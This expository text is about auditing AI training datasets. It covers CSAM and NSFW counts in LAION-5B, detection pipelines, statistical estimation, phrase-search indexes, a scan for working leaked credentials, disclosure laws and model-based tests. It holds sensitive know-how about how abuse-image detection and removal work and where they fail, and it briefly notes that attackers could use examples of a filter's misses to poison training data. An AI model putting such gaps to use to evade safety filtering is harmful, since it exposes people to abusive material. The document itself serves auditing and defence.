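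A search for "nun" could also return pornography because CLIP links the word to pornography more strongly than the captions do. To check this without CLIP, Birhane and colleagues took every image-caption pair with one of three words in its caption and counted how many also had a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot" in the caption or web address.

| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs that also have a listed term | Of these, tagged NSFW by LAION |
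|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |

So the search model was not the only cause, but the exact percentages are doubtful. A simple text match can also find "hot" in "photo", and "adult" in an advertisement for a nun costume in adult sizes, so the third column may include many harmless pictures. LAION's tag probably missed many explicit pictures. The three words together occur in only 0.02% of the captions, so no result for them could refute a claim about the whole dataset. A random sample of a few thousand pictures would have tested that claim.

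Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset after reviewing less than 0.0001% of it, or fewer than 5,850 pictures. If those pictures were a random sample, about one in eight pictures in the dataset would show a child from one of these two countries, which is clearly false. The organisation presumably looked where it expected to find such children, and it concludes only that there are likely many more.

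### Thiel's search for abuse images

The best-known audit of LAION-5B, David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory could not legally view such images, even to verify them, so every step had to work without anyone at Stanford seeing one.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, had written that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM without finding any. Thiel's first test, on links an outsider had reported to him, also produced no matches. He described what he did next in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

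Thiel used PhotoDNA, which Microsoft offers as an online service. By default it accepted five requests a second, so checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. He therefore started with pictures that LAION's own classifier had flagged as unsafe. The study examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

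Thiel sent PhotoDNA the links, and the service fetched and checked the pictures. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them. They rejected false matches and sorted the rest, although they could not always judge a person's age. Rejecting false matches mattered because the next step searched for images similar to the matches, so a false match would have led to more irrelevant images.

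That step was a nearest-neighbour search starting from the confirmed pictures. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that one round began with 27 matches and produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, more than three times the number the round started with, so checking only the flagged links would have given a much lower count.

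Thiel added two more checks. He ran pictures without a match through a classifier from Thorn, the child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to Canada for review. He also compared exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a database of known CSAM from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This comparison worked even for images whose links were dead.

| Step | What it could find | What it missed |
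|---|---|---|
| Selecting flagged links | pictures that LAION's classifier considered explicit | abuse images that the classifier considered harmless |
| PhotoDNA | known images, including many altered copies | new images, dead links |
| Outside verification | errors among the matches | images already offline, people of unclear age |
| Neighbour search | images similar to confirmed ones | images unlike any confirmed one |
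| Thorn's classifier | new images | dead links, images that it failed to recognise |
| Exact hashes | known images, even behind dead links | new images, any altered copy |

Together these steps produced 3,226 suspected items, and outside reviewers validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 are not necessarily false alarms, because reviewers cannot confirm a picture that has gone offline. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian centre confirmed matches "where possible".

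The 1,008 validated items make up about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. If that were the true rate, Thiel would have had to check about 17 million randomly chosen pictures to expect three matches. A targeted search was the only practical way to find this material, but it left the total unknown.

### An undercount and an upper bound

Thiel calls his report's count "inherently a significant undercount" because lists of known images are incomplete, pictures disappear from the web, classifiers for unsafe content make mistakes, and Stanford had no access to the pictures LAION originally downloaded.

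Thiel told Hendrix that the dead links alone might add 30% to 50% to the count. If 30% of the links are dead and they led to CSAM as often as the others, the total is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times what a search of the live links can find. The factor would be higher if hosts delete CSAM more often than other pictures, as he expects. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he found. He didn't say whether he meant the validated items, which would give about 2,000 to 5,000, or the suspected items, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000.

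LAION (2024) did its own count for Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. It compared hashes of the dataset's pictures, computed in early 2023, with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and with hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM that its partners knew of in July 2024, because many of the links are probably dead. It says the result refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links.

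The detailed counts don't support that conclusion. LAION lists 1,129 matches with the Canadian hashes, 18 with the British ones and 1,714 with Thiel's. LAION doesn't explain why these add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links it removed, but some links probably matched more than one list. If so, the Canadian and British hashes matched at most 1,147 of the removed links, and LAION removed at least 1,089, nearly half, only because of Thiel's hashes.

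A search using 16.2 million hashes missed almost half of the links that the combined lists identified. Some of the missed links may lead to images that were only suspected to be CSAM. Others may lead to altered copies, which PhotoDNA can recognise but an exact hash can't. LAION received 3,114 hashes from Thiel, and at least 1,400 of them matched nothing. This could happen if a website had re-saved an image between the two downloads.

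LAION also argues that about 1,228 of the removed links are very likely dead, because Thiel had validated only 1,008 as live. This assumes that Thiel had found every live link, which he denies in his report. LAION did not open any of the removed links, for legal reasons.

| Figure | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| 1,008 validated items | a minimum for CSAM that was still reachable through LAION-5B in late 2023 |
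| 3,226 suspected items | neither a minimum nor a maximum, because some may be harmless and the search missed others |
| 2,236 removed links | a maximum for working links among those that matched the lists, but not for new images or altered copies |
| Two to five times what Thiel found | nothing, because it is an informed guess |

The two accounts are compatible if we read each figure this narrowly. LAION-5B contained at least about a thousand such items, and plausibly several thousand, but nobody has measured the total.

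### What a cleaned release hides

According to Hendrix's interview, removing only the few thousand matched links would have amounted to publishing a directory of CSAM, because public datasets usually come with a history of changes. LAION avoided this by also removing many other pairs that its filters flagged as suspicious. One version of Re-LAION-5B lacks about 65 million of the original pairs, and a stricter version lacks 176 million. Even in the smaller removal, only one in 29,000 of the removed pairs is a matched link. People who hold a copy of the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete everything that is missing, without learning which links were illegal.

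The cleaned dataset is better for training new models, but it is a poor record of what older models learned from. Stability AI and others trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of the original. One older, lightly filtered version stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Someone who searched Re-LAION-5B to audit that model would greatly underestimate the harmful material in its training data. Human Rights Watch says models trained on the earlier dataset "cannot forget the now removed images".

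If a search tool's safe mode leaves out flagged pictures, an auditor who searches for nudity with safe mode on may find almost none, even in a dataset that contains millions of nude pictures. The auditor can check for this by first searching for a flagged picture known to be in the dataset.

Removal logs help auditors estimate what a dataset contained before it was filtered. Suppose an auditor takes a random sample from the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B and finds that 0.1% of it is explicit, or about 5.7 million pictures. Suppose also that a log showed that 90% of the 176 million removed pairs had explicit pictures. The auditor could then estimate that the original dataset contained about 164 million explicit pictures, or 2.8%, which the sample alone would not reveal.

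Such a log could list the number of removals for each reason, the filter and threshold used, and the results of a sample check. The sensitive links themselves would stay with an organisation that has the legal right to hold them. LAION published some of this information, but it doesn't fully explain the change in the dataset's size. LAION reports that Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, over 300 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, but that its filters removed only 65 million or 176 million.

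### Flags and websites as substitutes

Auditors often rely on easily available information, such as an existing flag or a website's name, because inspecting the items themselves would take too long. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for LAION's image-only NSFW flag and for hateful captions, based on 12.8 million English image-caption pairs.

If the picture had a flag, their model, which detects racism and misogyny, rated 6.25% of the captions as hateful. For pictures without a flag, the figure was only 0.24%. Hateful captions were thus 26 times as common with flagged pictures, which makes the flag look like a good place to start a search. But there are far more unflagged pictures. Hateful captions made up 0.344% of the whole sample, so the share $f$ of flagged pictures must satisfy

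$$6.25f+0.24(1-f)=0.344,$$

which gives $f\approx1.7\%$. It follows that nearly 70% of the hateful captions accompanied pictures without a flag. An audit restricted to flagged pictures would have missed more than two thirds of them. Some of the captions it missed describe sexual violence against women but accompany inoffensive pictures.

The model's scores are also an imperfect measure of hate. The model gave 0.9 out of 1 to a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants, though some readers would call the headline biased rather than hateful.

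Results from one dataset may not hold for a larger version. Birhane and colleagues used LAION-400M to estimate how many captions in the larger English dataset would meet a broader measure that also includes aggressive and targeted text. Their estimate was at most 7.1 million, but when they sampled the larger dataset directly, it rose to between 7.9 and 8.6 million. LAION had lowered its CLIP threshold by then, which may have let in worse captions.

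Hong and colleagues looked for explicit material in CommonPool by checking the websites the images came from instead of the images themselves. The internet company Cloudflare sorts websites into categories, and its NSFW category covers extremism and violence as well as nudity and pornography. Of roughly 400,000 image-text pairs from websites that Cloudflare had categorised, 4,104 came from NSFW sites. The same proportion of all 12.8 billion pairs would be about 130 million.

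The estimate shows that CommonPool's NSFW filter let through a large amount of material from sites where explicit images are common. The researchers did not look at the pictures, so the true number of explicit images could be lower or higher than 130 million. It could be lower because pornographic websites also have logos and ordinary portraits, and CommonPool's makers had already removed the pictures that the filter recognised. When Hong and colleagues read the 4,104 captions, they found explicit text in only 211. The number could be higher because their method leaves out every explicit picture from an ordinary website.

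Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 129 to 130 million, which is too narrow. Even if the 400,000 pairs were independent random draws, the margin of error would be

$$12.8\text{ billion}\times1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01026\times0.98974}{400{,}000}}\approx4\text{ million}$$

in each direction. The researchers drew websites rather than pairs, so one large pornographic site could shift the result considerably, and the real margin is wider still.

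### Estimating a total

If people can legally view the material and it isn't extremely rare, an auditor can combine a targeted search with random sampling. The method is called *stratified estimation*. The auditor divides the pool into groups, draws a random sample from each, and scales each result up to the size of its group. With $N_h$ items in group $h$, and $x_h$ hits among the $n_h$ items sampled from it, the estimated total is

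$$\hat T=\sum_h N_h\frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

In a hypothetical pool of a million pictures, a classifier has flagged 10,000. An auditor looks at 500 flagged and 500 unflagged pictures.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the pool | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Pictures sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Explicit pictures in the sample | 300 | 2 |
| Estimated explicit pictures in the pool | 6,000 | 3,960 |
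| 95% interval | 5,600 to 6,400 | 480 to 14,200 |

The estimated total is 9,960 explicit pictures. An auditor who looked only at the flagged pictures would have estimated 6,000 and missed about 40% of that total. But each explicit picture in the unflagged sample represents 1,980 in the pool, so finding one more would raise the total by almost 2,000. Combining the uncertainty of both samples gives an interval of about 6,500 to 20,200 for the total, so the flag's recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

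Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged pictures, so dividing the work equally is wasteful. Looking at about 70 flagged and 930 unflagged pictures instead would cut the typical error by a quarter. Estimating the total to within about 1,000 would require looking at some 18,000 unflagged pictures. The auditor may be able to look at fewer by creating a third group for pictures that scored just below the classifier's threshold and sampling it more heavily, because many of the misses are probably there.

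A plain random sample of 1,000 pictures from the whole pool would give an interval about as wide as the one in this example. But it would contain only about ten explicit pictures, compared with 302 in the stratified sample, so it would provide much less information about what the classifier flags correctly.

### Searching text for exact phrases

Auditors of text corpora have an advantage because a computer can find and count every occurrence of a phrase. What's In My Big Data, a set of tools that the Allen Institute for AI and others introduced in 2023, does both. Its search uses an index that has a list, for each word, of the documents that contain it. A query for two words returns the documents on both lists.

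Infini-gram (2024) can count phrases of any length in trillions of tokens. It stores the position of every token, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the text "the red pot and the red cup", numbering the words from 1, the sorted list is 4, 7, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1.

| Place in the list | Position in the text | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the red cup |
| 2 | 7 | cup |
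| 3 | 3 | pot and the red cup |
| 4 | 6 | red cup |
| 5 | 2 | red pot and the red cup |
| 6 | 5 | the red cup |
| 7 | 1 | the red pot and the red cup |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To count "the red", the program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it. These are at places 6 and 7, so the count is 2. The program finds each one by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 43 steps in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

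OLMoTrace (2025) applies the same technique to answers from the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It highlights passages in an answer that occur word for word in the training data and displays documents that contain them, which helps a reader check whether the model might have copied a sentence. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the sentence from that document, because it could have learned the same facts elsewhere or put together a common phrase by itself.

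All three tools depend on wording, so a search for "aspirin thins the blood" doesn't find "acetylsalicylic acid reduces clotting" or a French translation. A count of zero therefore means only that the phrase is absent, and the corpus may still cover the subject at length. A high count can also mislead, because the same page may appear many times. The duplicate rate itself depends on what counts as a copy. What's In My Big Data found that about half of the captions in the English part of LAION-5B were duplicates, whereas Birhane and colleagues cite nearly 30% for duplicate image-text pairs.

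To estimate how much of a corpus is about a subject, an auditor can use stratified estimation, for example by reading a sample of the documents that contain "aspirin" and another of those that don't. The index must also cover the right version of the corpus. A search for "sex" in the finished C4 should return nothing, so an auditor who wants to know what the word list removed has to search the version made without that list.

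### A scan for working keys

A computer can often check whether a match for a password or access key is real. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files in total. His company, Truffle Security, makes software that finds leaked keys, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The scan found 221,303 different credentials in 6,003 datasets, and every credential still worked when the company tested it.

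This test makes the results far more precise than a search by pattern alone, which produced almost only false alarms in mOSCAR. A working key can still be unimportant. Many of the database logins belonged to tutorials and hobby projects, and half of the databases of the most common type held less than 2.8 megabytes. But the scan also found 223 keys that allow changes to code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software, and a few of these belonged to people who work on widely used programs.

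The test also leaves out any key that its owner cancelled before the scan, although a model trained on the file could still have memorised it. The figure is therefore a minimum for the keys in these datasets, and it will fall as owners cancel more of them, even if the files stay the same. It also includes each key only once, however often the key appears. Ayrey found about 18 copies of one key, which entered the data because someone had pasted code into a chatbot whose conversations later became a public dataset.

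Coverage also affected the result. The original scan did not include Hugging Face's storage buckets, a separate place for keeping files. After Ayrey shared his findings with Hugging Face, its chief technology officer added support for the buckets to the scanning software, and the company has since found what Ayrey calls "a vast quantity of new keys" there.

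## What outsiders can learn about undisclosed training data

Most commercial developers do not let outsiders search their training data. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's data but not GPT-4's, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*. Journalists and researchers therefore often study open datasets instead. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of the *Washington Post*, which analysed C4 in place of the data behind ChatGPT, and calls such substitutes necessary but insufficient. An audit of C4 cannot show which filters OpenAI used or what they removed.

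Outsiders can learn about undisclosed training data by reading the developer's reports and the summaries that some laws require, inspecting the data during a lawsuit, or testing the finished model.

### Model reports

Reflection, an AI company, released the weights of its language model Beam in 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes some filters in great detail and others hardly at all. The table lists the information in the report's description of each filter. For comparison, the table also includes the safety filters of MONET, the open image dataset by Aubin and colleagues.

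| Filter | What it should remove | Share removed | Error rates | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, safety | NSFW text, sensitive personal data | not given | not given | not given |
| Beam, web page quality | poor pages | 63% of tokens by rules, then half of the rest by classifiers | agreement with labelled pages | comparison of models trained on differently filtered data |
| Beam, scanned pages | pages with runaway repetition | not given | precision 89.5%, recall 92.0%, false positives 0.06% | not given |
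| MONET, safety | NSFW pictures | 2.1% of pictures | not given | inspection of 100 nearest neighbours |

The scanned pages show what Reflection can measure when it wants to. It used a model to turn PDF pages into text, and this model sometimes got stuck and repeated a line endlessly. Such failures are rare, so Reflection tested its detector on a sample with extra pages from the riskiest groups, then weighted each page to make the results represent the whole collection. This is the same idea as stratified estimation. An outsider can even use the published rates to work out how common the failures are. If $\pi$ is their prevalence, then

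$$0.895=\frac{0.92\,\pi}{0.92\,\pi+0.0006\,(1-\pi)},$$

which gives $\pi\approx0.55\%$, assuming that every page without such a failure counts as clean. The detector therefore misses about one such page in every 2,300 pages.

Nobody can do this calculation for Beam's NSFW filter. The same sampling method would work, but people would have to agree on what counts as NSFW. Reflection writes that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. This suggests that Beam's filters did not specifically target subjects such as bioweapons, but the report doesn't confirm it.

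Reflection discloses much more about its quality filtering. Deduplication, rules and a classifier cut its English web data from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Reflection says it did not apply one common set of rules to every page because those rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its selected web pages on mathematics, code and science.

To compare quality classifiers, Reflection chose clearly good and clearly bad pages that classifiers were likely to misjudge, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. Given one good and one bad page, Reflection's own classifier ranked the good one higher 91% of the time. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did so 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Reflection chose the pages and defined quality itself, so the comparison is not independent, but readers can at least see what it tested.

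### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before that date. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what form the summary must take. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

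The template has a section on removing illegal content, in which developers describe in general terms measures such as word lists and classifiers. They do not have to report the share of data removed or any error rate. The section excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", so it does not cover quality filters. It also covers only content that is illegal under EU law, so a filter for legal pornography or textbook virology would seem to fall outside it.

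Other parts of the template reveal little more. Developers who used only part of a large public dataset must indicate their general approach to selecting that part. They report the size of their data after processing, in very broad ranges. The top range for pictures is "more than 1 billion". CommonPool, with 12.8 billion image-text pairs, would fall into the same range as DataComp-1B, the 1.4 billion pairs left after a filter removed nine tenths of CommonPool.

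Large developers must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, if they used content from them in training. If a medical site is missing from the list, a reader can't tell whether the crawler never visited it, a filter deleted its pages, or it had too little content to make the list.

California's AB 2013 requires even less detail about filtering. The law covers generative systems released since 1 January 2022 and sets a deadline of 1 January 2026 for the first disclosures, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. Developers must disclose "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", along with its intended purpose, according to the text on FindLaw. An earlier version of the bill would have required "a description" of any cleaning, according to committee analyses for the California Senate and Assembly. Under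 the final wording, a developer could arguably comply by writing that it filtered its data to improve quality and safety.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing, according to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*.

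### What developers have published

OpenAI's disclosure under the California law lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Orr considers the early disclosures too vague for copyright holders to determine whether a developer used their work.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training data that follow the EU template (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rule requiring these summaries, and older models still had more than a year to comply. The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five on 242 criteria.

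| Model | Transparency, whole document | Transparency, data processing |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 100% |
| Bielik | 88.0% | 98.7% |
| Bria | 87.0% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 52.0% |

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template. Apertus and Bria received full marks for data processing, but the template has no field for a filter's recall, so a perfect score does not mean anyone can check the filter. Phi-4 scored low because Microsoft omitted sections and gave evasive answers. In response to a question about data sources, for example, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

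*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes gaps in what disclosure rules specify, in how they are enforced, and in what disclosure achieves. For filtering, the first gap matters most, because stricter enforcement of either law would produce more complete summaries but no error rates.

### Lists of sources and the reasons behind them

Orr argues that even a detailed list of sources would not make developers accountable, because it would not explain why they included each source or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover pages or which pages they collect first, though both affect what text is available before any filtering.

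He also distrusts the tidy accounts that developers write afterwards. In *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators and found the work messy. Documentation often presents this work as a series of planned steps, which hides the points where someone could have decided differently.

C4's word list supports Orr's argument, because a list of C4's sources would not reveal that its makers had reused a search engine's word list. A developer who had to justify that choice in writing might have noticed that the list would delete text about sex education.

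But a developer's reason for using a filter doesn't show whether the filter worked. OpenAI explained clearly why it favoured recall over precision for DALL·E 2, but gave no recall figure. The most damaging findings about C4 came from counting what the list had deleted, which Dodge and colleagues could do without knowing why anyone chose the list. Outsiders need both the reasons and the measurements, and current laws require developers to disclose almost nothing of either beyond a general statement of purpose.

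### Why developers withhold details

Developers most often argue that their selection methods are trade secrets. The European Commission largely accepts this and designed its template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The argument is strongest for quality filters, because a competitor could copy a good one. It is weak for an NSFW filter's error rates, because a competitor could learn very little from them. Reflection published much of its quality pipeline, which has more commercial value, so trade secrecy alone can hardly explain why it gave no error rates for its safety filter. Reflection may never have measured them.

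Legal risk is another motive for nondisclosure. EleutherAI's *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that people often cite the threat of copyright lawsuits to explain why developers share less about their data. That threat explains the nondisclosure but doesn't justify it to the people whose work is in the data. Copyright risk also has little to do with how well a filter detects pornography.

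Privacy and the law on illegal material are better reasons for withholding information, but they apply only to the removed items, since publishing a count of deleted passwords or CSAM links would harm nobody.

A developer may also worry about revealing what its filter misses, because an attacker could use examples of misses to write poisoned pages that get through. A single recall figure is much less useful to an attacker, who would still have to find out which pages pass.

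*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the methods for removing dangerous knowledge can also remove historical events or political viewpoints. If someone filters a public dataset this way without disclosing it, developers who train on it may unknowingly pass the gap on to their models. Publishing how much a filter removed from each subject would make such gaps easier to notice.

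### Inspection in a lawsuit

A court can give at least the parties to a case access to training data that a developer refuses to disclose. In the *New York Times* and *Daily News* copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search training data on two virtual machines that it controlled.

In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours on these searches when OpenAI's engineers erased the lawyers' programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers said they could not rely on it to show where the articles had been used. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the material deliberately. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

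The dispute shows how much an inspection depends on the equipment. Experts who work on the developer's machines can search only the data loaded there, using the programs and computing power available. A person reading one document every ten seconds would get through 54,000 in 150 hours, about 0.005% of a billion-document collection. Experts therefore must rely on searches and samples, and the two sides often negotiate over both.

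Suppose they agree on search terms that find 60% of the relevant documents, and the developer loads 80% of its training data onto the machine. If the relevant documents are spread evenly through the training data, the search finds 48% of them. For a newspaper, distinctive sentences from its articles make good search terms. Someone looking for explicit text has no such list, and would miss text that uses euphemisms and text in most other languages.

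A random sample can test how much the search terms missed, but it has to be large. If 10,000 random documents contain nothing relevant, the 95% upper bound on the relevant share is still about 0.03% (by the rule of three), or 300,000 documents in a billion.

Copyright owners also want to know what a developer used, so an inspection will usually cover the final training data. To find out what a filter wrongly removed, experts would also need the rejected items, which the developer may not have kept. The public may learn little even from a thorough inspection, because courts commonly order the parties to keep the material confidential.

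### Tests of the finished model

Anyone with access to a model can test it on a subject that a filter should have removed. Reflection's model Beam correctly answered 52% of the questions in a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Whatever Reflection filtered out, Beam still learned enough virology to do well, either from the data that remained or in later training. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it can't show whether Reflection removed text on weapons.

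A low score would be harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the subject or its developer may have trained it to refuse. On another biology test, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, which lowered its score from 39.8% to 37.9%. A tester could learn almost nothing this way about the training data of a model that refuses most questions.

Friedrich and colleagues compared released image generators and found that the share of outputs with nudity stayed flat over the years, while the share with self-harm rose. This would fit developers filtering NSFW pictures but not other categories, though greater realism could also explain the rise, and developers' policies differ in what they cover. What auditors find also depends on their prompts, since ordinary prompts failed to reveal even heavily contaminated training data.

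*Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) notes that researchers cannot legally generate CSAM images, so it is unclear how they could test exhaustively whether a model can produce them. Researchers also rarely get access to the data they need to study the filters directly.

A different kind of test, called *membership inference*, tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. It uses the model's average surprise at a text of $T$ tokens,

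$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If a model predicts a text much better than similar texts it can't have seen, the text was probably in its training data. This test requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. A text that occurred only once among trillions of tokens is likely to have little effect on the model's predictions, so the test can miss it. A model can also predict a famous quotation well without having trained on its source, because the quotation occurs in so many other places.

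Even a weak test of this kind could help to check a filter if applied to many texts. Suppose it flags 60% of the texts that were in the training data and 40% of those that were not. An auditor runs it on 1,000 documents that the filter should have removed, and it flags 44% of them. If a share $s$ got past the filter, then

$$0.6\,s+0.4\,(1-s)=0.44,$$

so $s=20\%$ and the filter's recall for these documents is 80%. The sampling error is large, and the recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. The auditor also has to know that the documents were in the candidate pool, and needs some texts that were certainly in the training data to measure the 60%. For a closed model, that information would probably have to come from the developer.

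### A disclosure that outsiders could check

A developer could make a filter checkable without publishing its training data. The table lists what it would have to disclose, and to whom.

| Item | Who gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy, with reasons and borderline examples | public | judging whether the filter targets the right things |
| Method, version and threshold | public, or auditors if an attacker could exploit them | testing the filter on new items |
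| Counts before and after each step, by language and type of source | public | finding groups that lose unusually much |
| Error rates, with the size and design of the samples | public | calculating recall and its uncertainty |
| Log of every removal and its reason | auditors; totals to the public | tracing a change in the dataset to one filter |
| Removed and kept items | approved auditors, under supervision | drawing and labelling a fresh sample |

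For example, a developer might report that its NSFW filter removed 12 million of a billion pictures. In random samples, 1,100 of 2,000 removed pictures and 4 of 10,000 kept pictures were NSFW. Stratified estimation gives the filter a recall of about 94%, but because the sample contained only four misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 87% to 98%. The filter also removed an estimated 5.4 million harmless pictures. If the developer advertised a recall of 99.9%, these samples would cast doubt on the claim.

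The figures depend on which items are sampled, so a developer could draw several samples and publish the most flattering results. To prevent this, the developer could first give the auditor a fixed list of removed and kept items, identified only by number. The auditor would then choose numbers at random, and people who don't work for the developer would label those items. For CSAM, only organisations with legal permission could do the labelling.

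Checking the filter in this way would not show how it affects the model. To measure that, a developer could train a small model with and without the filter and publish both results, as several research teams have done. This costs far less than training a large model twice, although the filter may affect a large model differently.
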